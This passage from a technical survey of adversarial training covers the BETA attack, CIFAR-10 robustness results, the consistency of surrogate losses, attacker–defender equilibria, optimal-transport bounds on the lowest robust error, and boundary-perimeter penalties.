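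Cevher and colleagues prove that if this largest lead is positive, $\delta^*$ fools the model, and if it isn't, no allowed perturbation does. (Exact ties between logits need a convention.) The proof takes a few lines, because a model errs exactly when some wrong logit exceeds the correct one. The reformulation is exact, and the attacker can follow the gradients of the logits.

The defender then minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy at $\delta^*$:

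$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big].$$

The attacker and defender now optimize different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum. In Robey's summary, the attacker should maximize a lower bound on the classification error, while the defender should minimize an upper bound. With exact attacks, the new objective gives a tighter upper bound on the robust error than the old one, since the cross-entropy at $\delta^*$ is at least 0.69 whenever an error is possible and never exceeds the maximum cross-entropy. In the ten-label example, the cross-entropy at $\delta^*$ is 0.71, while the maximum is 2.21.

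The attack, which they named BETA (best targeted attack), works as follows:

1. For each wrong label, start from a random point in the threat set.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps that raise that label's lead, projecting back into the set after each step.
3. Compare the final leads and return the perturbation with the largest.

An attack that targets only the most probable wrong label can miss an adversarial example. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora) shows this with a linear classifier whose logits are $(2x_1,x_1,10x_2)$. The input $(1,0)$ gives $(2,1,0)$. With a budget of 0.3, label 2 can never overtake label 1, because its logit is always half as large. Label 3 starts with the lowest logit, but moving $x_2$ to 0.3 raises it to 3, above label 1's logit of 2.

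With ten labels and ten attack steps, the program needs about 91 forward and backward passes per image for each update, compared with 11 for ordinary adversarial training. With 1,000 labels, it would need 999 attacks per image.

BETA also discards eight of the nine perturbations that its attacks produce. A smoothed version keeps all nine and weights the loss at each by $e^{\mu M_j}$, where a larger $\mu$ puts more weight on the label with the largest lead. If two labels tie, their perturbations get equal weight, which partly addresses the problem of tied worst perturbations.

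### What the change achieved on CIFAR-10

Cevher and colleagues trained a small residual network, ResNet-18, with a budget of 8/255. They tested two versions of each network, the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and the last checkpoint.

| Training | No attack, best | PGD, 40 steps, best | PGD, 40 steps, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
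| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 47.8% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell 6.5 points for the PGD-trained network and 0.2 points for the network trained with ten-step BETA. With early stopping, the two were about equally robust, and BETA was 1.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. A developer who already stops early therefore gains little from BETA for roughly eight times the computation. The 20-step version of BETA did better under PGD, but the comparison does not include a network trained with 20-step PGD.

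The Auto-PGD columns show a smaller effect. The PGD-trained network's drop between checkpoints shrinks to 1.7 points. Its last checkpoint scores higher under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, so Auto-PGD missed perturbations that PGD found. The measured size of the overfitting therefore depends on the attack used.

Cevher and colleagues say that robust overfitting is caused by using the wrong surrogate loss. Their experiment shows that it nearly disappears in one setting, which is a weaker finding than their claim about the cause. Their explanation can be tested with two labels, where the cross-entropy attacker already maximizes the wrong label's lead over the correct one. If robust overfitting occurs there too, a misaligned attack can't be the reason.

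When used to test nine of the best networks on RobustBench, BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, with 30 steps from a single start and in about a fifth of the time. But a targeted version of Auto-PGD with the same number of steps did as well or slightly better on all nine. Evaluators had already moved toward attacks on the gap between logits. As Cevher and colleagues acknowledge, Gowal and others had found in 2019 that attacking several labels separately gives more accurate estimates.

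### A reflected loss with guarantees

Mianjy and Arora made a related proposal in 2023 for two labels. They reflect the logistic loss of the margin, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, about the origin, and the attacker maximizes

$$-\ln(1+e^{m}).$$

The reflected loss is always negative, so it lies below the zero-one loss. It rises as the margin falls, as cross-entropy does, so the same perturbation maximizes both, but their slopes differ. For an image that the model classifies correctly with a margin of 10, the slope of cross-entropy has size 0.00005, while that of the reflected loss is almost 1. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient therefore hardly moves when it uses cross-entropy.

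They tested this on a network trained without attacks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. An $\ell_2$ PGD attack with a budget of 2 caused an error of 0.3% when it used cross-entropy and 25.6% when it used the reflected loss. FGSM, which uses only the sign of the gradient, caused an error of 23.6% with either loss.

The reflected loss is concave in the margin, which allowed Mianjy and Arora to prove something that earlier convergence results had assumed or left out, namely that the attack itself succeeds. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which output $\max(\alpha z,z)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The data must be separable by a hyperplane with margin $\gamma$, and the $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than $\gamma$. To reach a robust error of order $e$, training needs a number of steps proportional to

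$$\frac{1}{(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2e^2},$$

and each step needs a number of attack steps proportional to $\varepsilon^2/e$. With $\gamma=1$, the first factor is 4 at a budget of 0.5 and 100 at a budget of 0.9. Unlike the result of Gao and colleagues, this one holds for any width.

The theorem counts only perturbations that make the network wrong by a small fixed margin, because an attack may need an unlimited number of steps to find one that barely changes the answer. Linear models don't need this restriction. Mianjy and Arora point out that a linear classifier would also be enough for data of this kind, but nobody had proved even this case for neural networks.

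For ten labels, they used a greedy version that attacks the most probable wrong label. Changing the attacker's loss gave them a proof but did not improve robustness. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with 16 attack steps, accuracy under PGD was 48.9% with ordinary training attacks and 48.8% with reflected ones.

### Why convex losses can fail even with a perfect attacker

Cross-entropy may be a poor substitute for robust error even when the attacker finds the worst perturbation. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches its lowest possible value also approaches the lowest possible error rate. In ordinary two-label classification, a convex loss of the margin is consistent whenever it slopes downward at zero, as logistic and hinge loss do. Adversarial consistency is the same property with worst-case loss in place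 of the surrogate loss and robust error in place of the error rate, and no convex loss has it.

For example, suppose two inputs, $a$ and $b$, are close enough that the attacker can turn either into the other, and both labels are equally likely at each. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no classifier does better. If a classifier instead has score 0.01 at $a$ and $-0.01$ at $b$, the attacker can move every input labelled $+1$ to $b$ and every input labelled $-1$ to $a$, so the classifier is always wrong. Yet its worst-case logistic loss is 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693. Shrinking the scores toward zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to 0.693, while the robust error stays at 100%.

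When both labels are equally likely, a convex loss is lowest on average at a score of zero. In ordinary classification, a score near zero is harmless in this case because either prediction is wrong half the time. Under attack, the score's sign can differ between neighboring inputs, so an attacker can change the prediction with a small perturbation.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that this is the only obstacle. Let $\phi(m)$ be a continuous, nonnegative loss that never rises with the margin and approaches zero for large margins. It is adversarially consistent if and only if

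$$\inf_{m}\ \tfrac12\phi(m)+\tfrac12\phi(-m)\ <\ \phi(0).$$

In words, committing to either label must cost less on average than staying undecided.

| Loss $\phi(m)$ | Cost of a zero score | Lowest average cost | Consistent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Hinge, $\max(1-m,0)$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m-1})$ | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
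| $\rho$-margin, $\min(1,\max(1-m/\rho,0))$ | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

For the $\rho$-margin loss, they also showed that a classifier's excess robust error is at most a constant times its excess surrogate risk. Although this loss is consistent, it is hard to train with because it equals 1 for every wrong answer, so its gradient is zero on the examples that most need correcting.

The theory also implies that the non-zero-sum formulation has no advantage with only two labels. The BETA attacker and the cross-entropy attacker then choose the same perturbation, so the new objective is the same as the old one and fails in the same way.

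### How the early results came to agree

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) began this line of work with linear models in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. They studied calibration, which is consistency considered at one input at a time, and showed that no convex loss is calibrated for the robust zero-one loss. In one simulated dataset, 10.4% of points lay within the perturbation budget of the boundary of the best classifier under a shifted hinge loss, compared with 1.2% under a shifted ramp loss, which caps the hinge.

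Bao and colleagues also stated that calibration implies consistency, as it does in ordinary classification over all possible classifiers. Awasthi and colleagues gave a counterexample. The robust loss at an input depends on the scores throughout the surrounding ball, so choosing the best score at each input separately may not produce a good classifier. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrected version, which also fixed their definition of calibration, and their main results still held. They added that convex losses can be calibrated when no input has labels that are close to equally likely.

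Awasthi and colleagues went further and concluded that no continuous surrogate is consistent under attack without assumptions about the data. The conflict with the table above comes from a definition. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that both earlier groups had counted a score of exactly zero as an error for either label. Under that rule, every convex loss is inconsistent even without an attacker, which contradicts the standard theory. A single input with equally likely labels is enough to show this, because the score that minimizes the loss is zero, which gives an error of 100% instead of 50%.

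Convex losses and the unshifted sigmoid are not calibrated for adversarial classification, even when a score of zero is always assigned the same label. Meunier and colleagues proved that shifted versions of losses like the sigmoid are calibrated, and conjectured that they are also consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed proved the conjecture when the classifier can be any measurable function. Their theorem doesn't cover restricted families such as linear models, for which Awasthi and colleagues found in simulations that many calibrated losses are not consistent.

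### How often the failure matters

The counterexample works only if the attacker is strong enough to make the classes indistinguishable. Meunier and colleagues showed that if some classifier has zero robust error, every loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also consistent under attack. Photographs perturbed within the usual budgets are probably closer to the zero-error case than to the counterexample, since people still recognize most of them.

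Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, showed that for data with a probability density, a convex loss is consistent for a given distribution if and only if the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, ignoring differences that don't affect that error. Suppose the two labels are equally common and their inputs follow normal distributions on a line, with equal variances and means 0 and 2. The best classifier is unique for budgets below 1. Above 1, every threshold is wrong more than half the time under attack, so always answering $+1$ and always answering $-1$ tie for best, and uniqueness fails. If both distributions have mean 0 and their variances differ, the best classifier is unique for every budget. Frank's examples are one-dimensional, and checking uniqueness in higher dimensions remains an open problem.

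Two papers from 2025 turned these yes-or-no answers into rates. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* bounds how far a classifier's robust error can be from the minimum, given how far its surrogate risk is from the minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves similar bounds for restricted families of classifiers and several labels, using smoothed losses designed for the adversarial setting. Morris and colleagues' geometric results avoid the issue by using the zero-one loss throughout, so they describe the ideal robust classifier rather than the one that cross-entropy training finds.

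### Two objectives and the missing gradient

Danskin's theorem lets the defender treat the perturbation as fixed when computing the gradient, because the perturbation maximizes the defender's own loss. If the attacker maximizes a different loss, a change in $\theta$ also affects the defender's loss by moving the perturbation, and the gradient must include that effect.

Suppose the attacker always replies with $\delta=\theta$, and the defender's loss is $\delta^2-\theta$. At $\theta=0.9$, holding $\delta$ fixed gives a slope of $-1$, so the defender raises $\theta$. But when the attacker's reply is included, the loss is $\theta^2-\theta$, whose slope is 0.8, so the defender should lower $\theta$. Like ordinary adversarial training, BETA training takes the gradient at the perturbation it found and leaves out the effect of $\theta$ on the attacker's reply.

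Optimization researchers treat such problems as bilevel, meaning the solution of one problem enters the objective of another. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (2025) writes adversarial training with separate losses for training and attack, and recovers the min-max problem when the two objectives are exactly opposed. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) estimates the missing term by running PGD at slightly different parameters and comparing the resulting perturbations. It still uses cross-entropy for both training and attack, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10/255.

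*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also applies separate objectives to language models. It trains one model to write harmful or misleading prompts and another to answer them. Each maximizes its own reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

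## Equilibria and exact solutions, 2020 to 2026

Consistency theory compares a surrogate loss with the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach. Since about 2020, mathematicians have worked out what that lowest error is, which classifier reaches it, and whether the game between attacker and defender has a saddle point. They mostly study the zero-one loss itself and assume both players can find their best moves exactly.

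### When the order of moves matters

Game theorists call a saddle point of such a game a Nash equilibrium. It is pure if both players make fixed choices and mixed if they randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with inputs on a line. Half the inputs have label $-1$ and lie at 0. The other half have label $+1$ and lie at $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. The attacker may move each input by up to 1, and the defender has only two classifiers. The attacker always moves the $+1$ inputs to 0, where both classifiers predict $-1$. The attacker's only remaining choice is where to move the inputs that start at 0. The table gives the error rate.

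| Classifier | Attacker sends them to $-1$ | Attacker sends them to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers $+1$ only below $-0.5$ | 100% | 50% |
| Answers $+1$ only above $0.5$ | 50% | 100% |

The error is 100% if the defender moves first and 50% if the attacker does. A defender who picks a classifier by tossing a coin has a 75% error whatever the attacker does, and an attacker who tosses a coin causes a 75% error against either classifier. These two strategies form the mixed equilibrium that von Neumann's theorem guarantees for a finite game.

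The coin helps only if the attacker must move before the toss. An attacker who can submit the same input twice gets two tosses, which raises the chance of fooling the defender at least once on a $-1$ input from 50% to 75%.

The gap between 100% and 50% also depends on the defender's short list of classifiers. A classifier that always answers $-1$ is wrong half the time, and the attacker can force every classifier to be wrong at least that often by moving all inputs to 0. Once the defender may use this classifier, the value is 50% whichever player moves first, and the defender doesn't need to randomize. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved more generally that with two labels and the zero-one loss, the game has a pure equilibrium if the defender may assign the labels to any regions of ordinary Euclidean space.

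### Mixing classifiers

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that their two-label game has no pure equilibrium. Their result differs from the one above because their attacker incurs a penalty, either a fixed amount $\lambda$ for each altered input or an amount that grows with the distance moved. Such an attacker moves only the inputs that can cross the decision boundary. After the attack, no $+1$ inputs remain in the strip just inside the $+1$ region, so the defender does better to answer $-1$ there, which makes the original attack ineffective. Without a penalty, the attacker loses nothing by pushing every input toward the boundary. With two normal distributions, this leaves the best boundary where it was, which gives a pure equilibrium.

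They also proved that, when the attacker is penalized, a mixture of two classifiers outperforms any single one. Suppose $\lambda=0.3$. Let $h_1$ be the classifier with the lowest ordinary error, and let $h_2$ be the best reply to an attack on $h_1$. $h_2$ swaps the two answers of $h_1$ within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. The defender uses $h_1$ with probability 0.8 and $h_2$ otherwise.

- Against $h_1$ alone, the attacker nets $1-0.3=0.7$ on each correctly classified input in the strip.
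- Against the mixture, the same move fools only $h_1$ and nets $0.8-0.3=0.5$. Leaving the input alone nets 0.2, because $h_2$ gets it wrong.
- Inputs just outside the strip are newly exposed, since the attacker can push them to where $h_2$ is wrong. But this gains 0.2 for a price of 0.3, so it isn't worth doing.

The proof requires the probability of $h_1$ to exceed both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, that probability must approach 1, so the theorem establishes no advantage for mixtures under the standard objective, which does not penalize the attacker for perturbing inputs.

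In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the defender used a PGD-trained network with probability 0.8 and otherwise a second network, trained in the ordinary way on adversarial examples for the first. They reported 55% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack adapted to the mixture, at a budget of 8/255, against 42% for PGD training alone. The 55% is probably too high. An attacker who ignored the second network would cut the first network's accuracy to about 42%, so even if the second were always right, the mixture's accuracy would be at most $0.8\times42\%+0.2\times100\%=53.6\%$. The adapted attack therefore seems to have missed perturbations that a simpler attack would have found.

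Meunier and colleagues proved that, under the standard objective, the min-max and max-min values are equal for any set of classifiers if both sides can randomize. The defender mixes classifiers, and the attacker may move one input to several points with different probabilities. The theorem requires a bounded loss that can jump up but not down at any single input, so that the attacker's maximum exists. The zero-one loss qualifies if a score of exactly zero counts as an error. For any tolerance, the defender has a mixture that comes that close to the common value. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers, or if the parameter set is compact and the loss can't jump up as the parameters reach a limit.

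Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and found them only a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. Training two networks took about four times as long as standard adversarial training, and four networks took twelve times as long. Meunier and colleagues thought it difficult to draw precise conclusions from so few runs.

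### Best replies that never settle

Even when an equilibrium exists, the attacker and defender may not reach it by taking turns. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier with the hinge loss and a penalty on squared weights. In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the defender then finds the optimal weights for the perturbed data.

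Suppose a feature averages 0.1 for label $+1$ and $-0.1$ for label $-1$, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.25. If the weight on the feature is positive, the attacker lowers the feature by 0.25 for label $+1$ and raises it by 0.25 for label $-1$. The averages become $-0.15$ and 0.15, so the defender makes the weight negative. The attacker then reverses both shifts, the averages become 0.35 and $-0.35$, and the defender makes the weight positive again. Spam filters went through a similar cycle in the word-adding game of 2004.

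Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its average is no larger than the budget, and prove that the weight on such a feature never keeps its sign from one round to the next. They assume that the averages for the two labels are equal in size and opposite in sign, and that the features are independent given the label. If there are many non-robust features and the weight penalty is strong enough, the weights never converge.

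The same game has an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the classifier is the same and puts zero weight on all non-robust features. In the example, the attacker at equilibrium shifts the feature by exactly 0.1, less than the maximum of 0.25, so that its average is zero for both labels and the defender has no reason to use it. Training on a mixture of the two extreme attacks would also bring the average to zero if, for the $+1$ label, 70% of the perturbations lowered the feature by 0.25 and 30% raised it by 0.25.

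On artificial data with 2,000 features, the alternating method reached 100% accuracy on unaltered inputs and 0% under attack. For linear models, a formula gives the exact worst-case loss. Minimizing that loss reached 70% accuracy with and without the attack, because the one robust feature matched the label 70% of the time.

This cycle occurs only if the defender fits each round's attack completely. Ordinary adversarial training takes one parameter step and then attacks again, which for a linear model is a subgradient step on the worst-case loss. In Balcan and colleagues' experiment on handwritten 0s and 1s, the alternating method was about as robust as the exact one when it took one gradient step per attack, but its robust accuracy fell by about 10 points with two steps and almost 20 with three. A developer who collects attacks on the current model and then trains on them for a long time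 is therefore closer to the theorem's assumptions than one who runs the usual loop.

Proofs that the usual training loop reaches an equilibrium need strong assumptions. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) proved that alternating gradient steps reach one when both players are two-layer networks with smooth units and the payoff is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's. The required width grows as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, with the other constants set to 1, that is about 40 billion units. The theorem also requires the attacker to be a network, whereas PGD searches for each perturbation separately.

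### The lowest possible robust error

The Bayes classifier has the lowest ordinary error, and the adversarial Bayes classifier has the lowest robust error. Suppose two labels are equally common, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 4 for label 0 and from 3 to 7 for label 1. Between 3 and 4 the labels are equally likely, so any classifier is wrong half the time there. The lowest ordinary error is therefore 12.5%, which a threshold at 3.5 achieves.

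With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can push every label-0 input above 3 and every label-1 input below 4 across this threshold. That is a quarter of each class, so the robust error is 25%. No other classifier does better, because each label-0 input between 2 and 4 has a label-1 counterpart exactly 1 to its right. The attacker can move both to their midpoint, where any classifier gets one of them wrong. These pairs make up half of all inputs, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

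Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that this pairing argument always gives the exact answer for two equally common labels:

$$\text{lowest robust error}=\tfrac12\,(1-D_\varepsilon).$$

Here $D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest share of pairs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, over all ways of pairing one class with the other. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, like computing the Wasserstein distance. In the example, $D_\varepsilon$ is 0.75 without an attacker, 0.5 at a budget of 0.5 and 0 at a budget of 1.5. From a budget of 1.5 upward, every input can be paired with one from the other class at most $2\varepsilon$ away, so no classifier does better than random guessing. The merged data are a least favorable distribution in Wald's sense. The 2022 paper extended the formula to labels that are not equally common.

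The formula also applies to finite datasets. The 7 and the 9 that Goodfellow found in MNIST are 3.21 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, so an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.61 can turn both into the same image. Pydi and Jog calculated the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, and found cases where it was above zero even on the training images. A minimum error of zero is less informative, because new images may fall between training images that are far apart.

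### Three or more labels

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim extended the transport account to several classes, where the attacker can move inputs from more than two classes to the same point. The best attack is then the solution to a transport problem that matches all the classes at once.

With three labels, randomization can help even a defender who may use any classifier. Suppose three equally common labels have one input each, at the corners of a triangle with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can move any two inputs to the midpoint between them, but can't move all three to the center, which is about $1.15\varepsilon$ from each corner. A fixed classifier gives each midpoint one label, and an input is safe only if both of its midpoints carry its label. At most one of the three inputs can be safe, so the robust error is at least two thirds.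 A classifier that picks either nearby label with equal probability at each midpoint has a robust error of one half. The attacker can guarantee an error of at least one half by moving each input to either of its midpoints with equal probability.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, allow such probabilistic classifiers and study how the lowest robust risk behaves when it is estimated from $n$ examples. They prove two central limit theorems, which state that the random error in an estimate approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. The first describes how the risk computed from a sample varies around its average over repeated samples. That average can differ from the true risk because a classifier chosen to fit the sample performs better on the sample than on new data. The second is centered at the true risk of a smoothed version of the problem.

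Both theorems need the transport problem to have an essentially unique dual solution. Kim and Kwon proved this uniqueness for two labels when each class has a probability density and its inputs form one connected region. Their analysis also uses an attacker's cost that varies regularly with distance, unlike a hard budget, where the cost jumps from zero to infinity at the edge of the ball. They illustrate the problem with three classes that can all meet at one point until one of them moves slightly farther away. For two labels, they also proved that the robust classifier is unique and that the saddle points computed from samples converge to the true one. These results concern the best classifier of any form, so they don't give error bars for a trained network.

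### A penalty on the decision boundary

Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, rewrote the robust error for two labels as the ordinary error plus a penalty. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1. Then

$$\text{robust error}(A)=\text{ordinary error}(A)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

where $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$ is the probability that an input is correctly classified but lies within $\varepsilon$ of the region with the other answer. These are exactly the inputs that only an attack makes wrong. Dividing the probability by $\varepsilon$ turns the weight of a thin strip along the boundary into something like the boundary's length, counted more heavily where there is more data. The identity is exact for every budget and every distance.

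For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The true label is 1 for inputs above 5 or between 2 and 2.4, and 0 elsewhere. Each boundary point adds $2\varepsilon/10$ to the robust error.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Penalty, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | Robust error | Penalty, $\varepsilon=0.15$ | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the island (three boundary points) | 0% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 9% |
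| Ignores the island (one boundary point) | 4% | 1% | 5% | 3% | 7% |

The two classifiers tie at a budget of 0.1. Above that, the best robust classifier misclassifies the island and has an ordinary error of 4%, while the Bayes classifier has an ordinary error of zero.

For linear models, the penalty falls on the weights and is related to the boundary penalty. An input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a linear boundary when the absolute value of its score is less than $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. In the earlier example with weights $(2,-1,0.5)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25, the boundary penalty is the share of inputs with a margin between 0 and 0.875. Doubling all the weights doubles both the margins and the dual norm, so this share stays the same. With a surrogate loss, however, the penalty depends on the size of the weights.

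The new form also makes the problem convex. Bungert and colleagues replace the set $A$ with a function $u$ that gives each input a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability of answering 1. The penalty becomes a total variation, which measures how much $u$ changes within distance $\varepsilon$ of each input. Thresholding any solution $u$ gives an optimal fixed classifier, so randomizing does not help when there are two labels and classifiers are unrestricted. They also use this form to prove that an optimal classifier exists under technical conditions. The problem is convex over all functions $u$, but not over the parameters of a neural network that computes $u$.

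### Small budgets

When several classifiers tie for the lowest ordinary error, even a tiny perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ can break the tie. In the example with overlapping classes, any way of dividing the interval from 3 to 4 between the two labels gives an error of 12.5%, even a hundred alternating stripes. Each extra boundary point adds $\varepsilon/4$ to the robust error, so a single threshold has the lowest robust error. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves more generally that, as the budget shrinks to zero, the solutions of adversarial training approach a Bayes classifier with the smallest boundary, weighted by the data.

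Morris and colleagues showed that the distance between the robust boundary and the Bayes boundary is at most of order $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt\varepsilon$, assuming that the difference between the two labels' densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. An earlier bound was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ for $d$ input dimensions, which is 0.9985 for a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 0.01, too large to be useful. The powers of $\varepsilon$ in the new bounds don't depend on $d$, but the constants typically do, and for smooth boundaries the constant grows in proportion to $d$.

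The constant must also cover features that disappear. In a smoothed version of the island example, the best classifier drops the island at a budget of about 0.1, which leaves some of the island's points about 3 from the nearest input labeled 1. A bound proportional to $\varepsilon$ would need a constant of about 30. Earlier work had shown that robustness and accuracy can conflict badly when the defender may use only linear classifiers. Morris and colleagues' result is compatible with this because their defender may use a classifier of any shape. They extended the result to finite samples, but the number of examples must be at least of order $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. With two inputs ($d = 2$) and a budget of 0.01, that is between a million and a trillion examples.

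### Ties between attacks

Computing the exact solution requires minimizing a penalty that has kinks wherever two perturbations tie. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (Bungert and Schmitt, 2026) derives the penalty's subgradients for two labels by rewriting it as a maximum over random walks, which assign each input a probability distribution over the points within its budget. Suppose a label-0 input has $u=0.2$, and the highest value within its budget is 0.7, at two points. It contributes $0.7-0.2=0.5$ to the penalty (before dividing by $\varepsilon$), and a walk reaches this value by going to either point or by choosing between them with any probabilities. Each such walk gives a subgradient, much as each weighted average of tied gradients does in the convex version of Danskin's theorem.

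When $u$ is continuous and vanishes far from the data, some walk reaches the maximum, and these walks describe all the subgradients. The optimal classifiers are merely bounded, and for such functions usually no walk reaches the maximum and the subgradients exist only as limits. Image-processing researchers have used a similar formula for the ordinary total variation to build algorithms that provably converge. Bungert and Schmitt expect the same approach to work for adversarial training, but their paper develops only the theory.
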